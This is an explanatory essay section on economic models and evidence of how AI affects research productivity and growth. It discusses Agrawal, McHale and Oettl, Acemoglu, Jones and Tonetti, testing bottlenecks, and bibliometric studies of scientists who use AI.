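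Agrawal and colleagues don't estimate any of their parameters. Their charts use made-up values, including 100 ideas and a φ between 0.1 and 0.3 for researchers working alone. At those values, a researcher can reach between 1.6 and 4 ideas, which allow only 3 to 16 combinations, a very small number to search. The four companies are the chapter's only specific examples of AI in use. They show that people were building tools for both kinds of search by 2018, but not that the tools had raised φ or θ. The model is therefore most useful for separating the ways AI could affect research, and it cannot forecast the size of any of these effects.

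### From finding ideas to testing them

In the 2019 model, better search turns directly into new knowledge. But a chemist with a promising molecule must still make and test it, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl put this step at the centre of their later work. *Superhuman science* (*Journal of Evolutionary Economics*, 2023) describes research as a pipeline in which a prediction model ranks the candidates by their chance of success, and researchers then screen and test those worth the expense.

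When researchers run all their tests at the same time, better prediction raises the expected value of the research but can raise or lower the number of tests. Suppose they need only one success, which is worth ten times the cost of a test. If every candidate has a 5% chance of success, none is worth testing. At 20%, the best number of tests is four, which gives a 59% chance of at least one success. At 80%, the best number is two, which gives a 96% chance. An improvement from 5% to 20% therefore increases laboratory work, while a further improvement to 80% reduces it.

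If researchers want every success they can find, such as several drugs that each suit different patients, better prediction gives them more candidates to test. Expensive tests or unreliable screens then become a bottleneck and reduce the gain from AI. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually relieve some of these bottlenecks, for instance by predicting that a drug will be toxic before anyone pays for a trial.

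Another paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023, published in *Research Policy* in 2024), deals with the order and speed of testing. In its model, researchers start with the most promising candidate and work down the list until they succeed or the next candidate is not worth testing. Compared with testing everything at once, this saves the remaining tests after an early success but takes longer. If each candidate has a 20% chance of success, researchers with a long list need five tests on average, which take five years if each test takes a year and five weeks if each takes a week.

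Laboratories with slow tests tend to run many in parallel, while those with fast tests can run them one after another. Agrawal and colleagues argue that public money could help laboratories move from slow, parallel testing to fast, sequential testing. Their example is "self-driving labs", in which a robot tests the AI's predictions and the AI learns from the results. Without such investment, much of the gain from better prediction could be lost.

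These two models concern fixed sets of designs, such as molecules or amino acid sequences, and do not calculate economy-wide growth. In 2023 Agrawal and colleagues thought the earlier model, in which AI combines ideas of any kind, might suit an AI with human-like general intelligence, but that the tools then in use were narrower. By 2026 they described language models as impressive at combining ideas, though they still expected human judgment to remain indispensable.

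That description comes from Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, where they return to economic growth and divide research into four stages. They now write that it is "trivial to produce explosive growth rates" in models of combinatorial search. They therefore consider only changes in the steady-state growth rate, and would call even a rise from 2% to 4% transformational. In the 2019 formula, with the population growing at 1% and no duplication, that would require φ to rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

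The 2026 model instead lets a team draw on all A ideas, rather than A^φ, and again takes the complexity parameter to zero. Discoveries are then proportional to A, as in Romer's original version, so a single lasting improvement in research tools permanently raises the growth rate. Agrawal and colleagues chose these assumptions to keep the model simple and consistent with Romer's, so the permanent increase results from the model's set-up and is not a finding about AI.

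## Whether AI has raised research productivity: the disputed points and the evidence

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely, partly because some economists count its effect on research and others don't. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, leaves it out and adds up the savings on tasks that people already do. If AI cut costs by 12% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, for example, total factor productivity would rise by 0.6%. Acemoglu estimates a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. He excludes revolutionary changes to science because they "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

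### How soon a change in research would affect growth

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about Acemoglu's paper, objects that his ten-year estimate would mislead readers if many of the gains came in years ten to fifteen. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If AI-aided research added one percentage point a year to growth, but only from the end of the eighth year, output would be 2% higher after ten years and about 12% higher after twenty, so an accurate ten-year estimate would miss most of the effect.

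Charles Jones made the case for counting research in a 2024 paper that Agrawal and colleagues quote. He argued that once machines can produce ideas, the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit growth. He considered growth of 10% a year, not as a forecast but as a thought experiment about how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return.

Jones's later work is more cautious. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy with "weak links", tasks that cannot easily be replaced by doing more of another. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. They set it at 0.3, where every task is essential. At that value, output would rise by less than a fifth even if AI could do all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, at no cost and without limit. Output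 would rise by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. History offers some support for weak links. Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive (recounted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Those calculations cover a single round of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation also speeds up research, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Growth therefore accelerates, but slowly. In the January 2026 version, output is 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above after 40. In the March version, which they still mark as preliminary, income per person is 13% above trend in 2060.

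These figures assume that machines keep improving relative to workers by 3.6 percentage points a year, the pace of the whole private business sector since 1950. When Jones and Tonetti instead use the computer industry's pace of 9.5 points, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster case starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate, so it does not describe the recent economy, but it shows that weak links alone do not guarantee a slow transition.

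The 3.6-point figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how quickly firms automated their tasks. Jones and Tonetti got that estimate from ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

A more important assumption for research productivity is that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so in the model AI cannot automate research before it automates nursing or building work. If laboratories automate faster than hospitals and building sites, the model will understate AI's early effect on ideas. On the other hand, Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and colleagues a steep rise in the difficulty of research: each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the growth that a given research budget produces to one-eighth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists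 talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links.

AI could also raise research productivity without visibly speeding up economic growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, even as electricity, engines and semiconductors arrived. Perhaps those inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. If research productivity would otherwise fall by 5% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, AI would have to raise it by about two-thirds over a decade just to keep it level.

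Researchers also could not learn much about today's systems from older data. Agrawal and colleagues cite a survey by Trišović and colleagues, who found that only about 0.9% of scientific papers in 2024 used foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include language models. The typical model that scientists adopted was 26 times smaller than the typical new release.

### More discoveries or a new bottleneck

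Even if AI makes part of research much cheaper, total output may rise by less, because the remaining parts still take time and money. The 2026 model by Agrawal and colleagues divides research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Research productivity is the productivity of the four stages multiplied together. The table gives an example with made-up numbers. Each team has enough scientists to run, in one month, the average number of tests needed for one success.

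| | Before AI | Designs five times better | Questions twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a question in a month | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the question leads to an idea | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a test succeeds | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Tests per scientist per month | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Scientists in the team | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Discoveries per team per year | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
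| Discoveries per scientist per year | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Better designs raise productivity fivefold by letting two scientists make as many discoveries as ten did before. Total output rises only if the other eight form new teams and find questions and ideas of their own. With better questions, by contrast, the existing team makes more discoveries.

Multiplying the stages also makes bottlenecks look milder than they often are. In this formula, a fivefold improvement in design always raises productivity fivefold, however slow testing is. But the time a project takes is the sum of the time spent on each stage, so speeding up design fivefold does not speed up the whole project fivefold.

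In drug development, for example, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a company that reported taking 18 months to get from discovery to a drug candidate ready for preclinical work, instead of at least five to six years. But clinical trials take more than ten years, according to Oettl (2026) in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*. If we add ten years of trials to both figures, AI would shorten the whole path from about 15½ years to 11½. The early work would go more than three times as fast, but the total time would fall by only about a quarter. This calculation leaves out that AI might help more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail in trials.

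In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) allows for bottlenecks of different strengths. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go twice as fast. A more intelligent system would add nothing further unless it could do more of the tasks. With weak bottlenecks, the same system could multiply the rate of progress. Jones therefore wants researchers to measure these three quantities in each field, since a high score on an AI benchmark is little evidence of progress in cancer treatment unless the benchmark covers tasks that are holding that field back.

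The best-known test case is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. This finding supports the idea that the bottleneck moved to testing, but it conflicts with the four-stage model, in which better designs make teams smaller. The likely reason is that the model's team looks for one successful design, whereas a real laboratory with many good predictions can pursue several. Agrawal and colleagues also cite Kim (2025), who found that such tools speed up work where data are plentiful but may not by themselves lead scientists into areas where data are scarce.

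A long list of untested candidate materials is a poor measure of research productivity, because few of them may work. For example, scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to train a model to find materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics told the *Financial Times* that the proposed materials did not bind carbon dioxide well enough. One of the scientists replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively.

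Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed reports of faster biomedical research and concluded that current general-purpose AI could roughly double the speed of this research, and that future systems might speed up mental tasks as much as 100-fold and physical tasks 25-fold. In their examples, the gains depend heavily on the setting. One protein-engineering project took six months with AI and automated testing, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months otherwise. Its developers thought it could take one or two weeks if the system ran continuously. Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. The researchers thought large gains were plausible in writing and reviewing papers, which would save scientists time but would not make cells grow faster.

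### Fields where checking is cheap

Mathematics and computer science avoid many of these delays. Scientists can test a program by running it, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof mechanically. Oettl argues that software looks different from drugs and chips because AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without doing anything in the physical world. If AI doubled productivity at each stage, total productivity would rise 16-fold.

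Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that human judgement will remain indispensable in at least some stages of research for about the next ten years. By judgement they mean the ability to see what matters in a situation, including possible situations that nobody has observed. In mathematics, they expect AI to suggest proof strategies while a mathematician provides the "high-level intuition" and makes sure that the strategy is sound. Charles Jones similarly points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

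The case for this assumption is weaker in mathematics, where proofs can be easy to check. Agrawal and colleagues themselves mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solves competition problems and produces proofs that a computer can check. When a wrong proof takes almost no effort to reject, an AI system can try many strategies and keep one that works. It still needs some way to choose which to try, because there are far too many possible proofs to test them all, but it can make many more bad guesses than a chemist can.

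The assumption is safer in laboratory science, where data are often scarce and a wrong guess can waste months of work. It is also safer for new theories that address problems nobody has posed yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for this kind of originality by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

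Agrawal and colleagues allowed that AI might eventually match human judgement, and their own evidence suggested that the gap was closing quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles whose rules a solver must infer from a few examples, the best AI score rose from a few per cent in 2025 to 54% in January 2026, close to the average person's 60%. They still expected a gap to persist across the wide range of tasks that need judgement.

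Even in mathematics, making results easy to check does not remove every bottleneck. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still decide whether the theorem is valuable and try to understand why it is true. Proving theorems faster also raises economic growth only if somebody finds a use for them.

### Gains for scientists and gains for science

Individual scientists who use AI appear to do very well. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as other scientists, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and the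 scientists who followed it up engaged with one another 22% less.

The comparison does not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Scientists in large, well-funded laboratories probably publish more anyway and have better access to computers, data and programmers. Ambitious scientists may also take up new methods sooner. If a single AI paper is enough to make its author a "user", someone who writes thirty papers is more likely to qualify than someone who writes three, simply because they have more chances to use AI.

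Other estimates are much smaller. Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), whom Agrawal and colleagues also cite, studied preprints posted between 2018 and 2024. Scientists who adopted language models posted 36% more papers in the archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, 53% more in the biology archive, and 60% more in the social science archive. These figures may partly reflect faster writing, which does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

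Some of the individual gains cannot be added together to measure the gain to science as a whole, because scientists partly compete for citations and leadership posts, and one scientist's gain can be another's loss. More papers would mean more knowledge if they contained different discoveries, but not if many scientists used the same tools on the same data. This is the "stepping on toes" effect again. With λ at 0.75, tripling the amount of research would raise the output of new ideas only about 2.3 times, and more crowding would make the increase smaller still.

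The extent of crowding is uncertain. A narrowing of 4.6% is small compared with a tripling of papers, and scientists may be choosing problems they can now solve. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who searched with AI drew on more diverse sources, which suggests less crowding. The two findings are compatible, since scientists can read more widely while still working on the same popular topics.

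Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, looked at originality as well as output. They compared 697,551 papers that used AI as a research method with 430,165 that did not, published between 2004 and 2024. After adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar differences, they found that AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of sources and about 10 points more likely to be among the most cited after ten years. On measures of creativity that combine novelty with citations, AI papers had an advantage of 4.8 to 11.6 points.

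Part of the novelty result follows from how Ding and colleagues measured novelty. A biologist who applies an image-recognition program has to cite both biology and computer science, which makes the list of sources unusual whether or not the paper contains an original idea. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain much of the result for papers that use AI as a ready-made tool. Those papers were 19 points more likely to have unusual combinations of sources, but only about 2 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused. Papers in which scientists adapted an AI system to their own problem were 10 points more likely to introduce such a phrase.

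This pattern fits the idea that AI is a way to search for combinations, and it suggests that scientists gain more new concepts when they reshape the tool. But this is again a correlation, and scientists who can adapt an AI system may have had more original projects to begin with. The data also miss scientists who used a language model to think of an idea or write the text without mentioning it.

Research funding may push researchers further towards familiar topics. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues, which found that applications to the US National Institutes of Health written with AI were more likely to win funding but differed less from earlier research. If that advantage lasts, each applicant has a reason to use AI, even if funders end up with a less varied set of projects.

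Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a more extreme possibility in a theoretical model that Agrawal and colleagues discuss. In the model, people who learn for themselves also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI advice tailored to each person's problem reduces the need to learn, so each person can make better decisions while general knowledge shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually disappears. This result depends on the assumption that AI does not replenish general knowledge itself. That assumption is harder to defend in mathematics, where AI can produce proofs that people can read and check.
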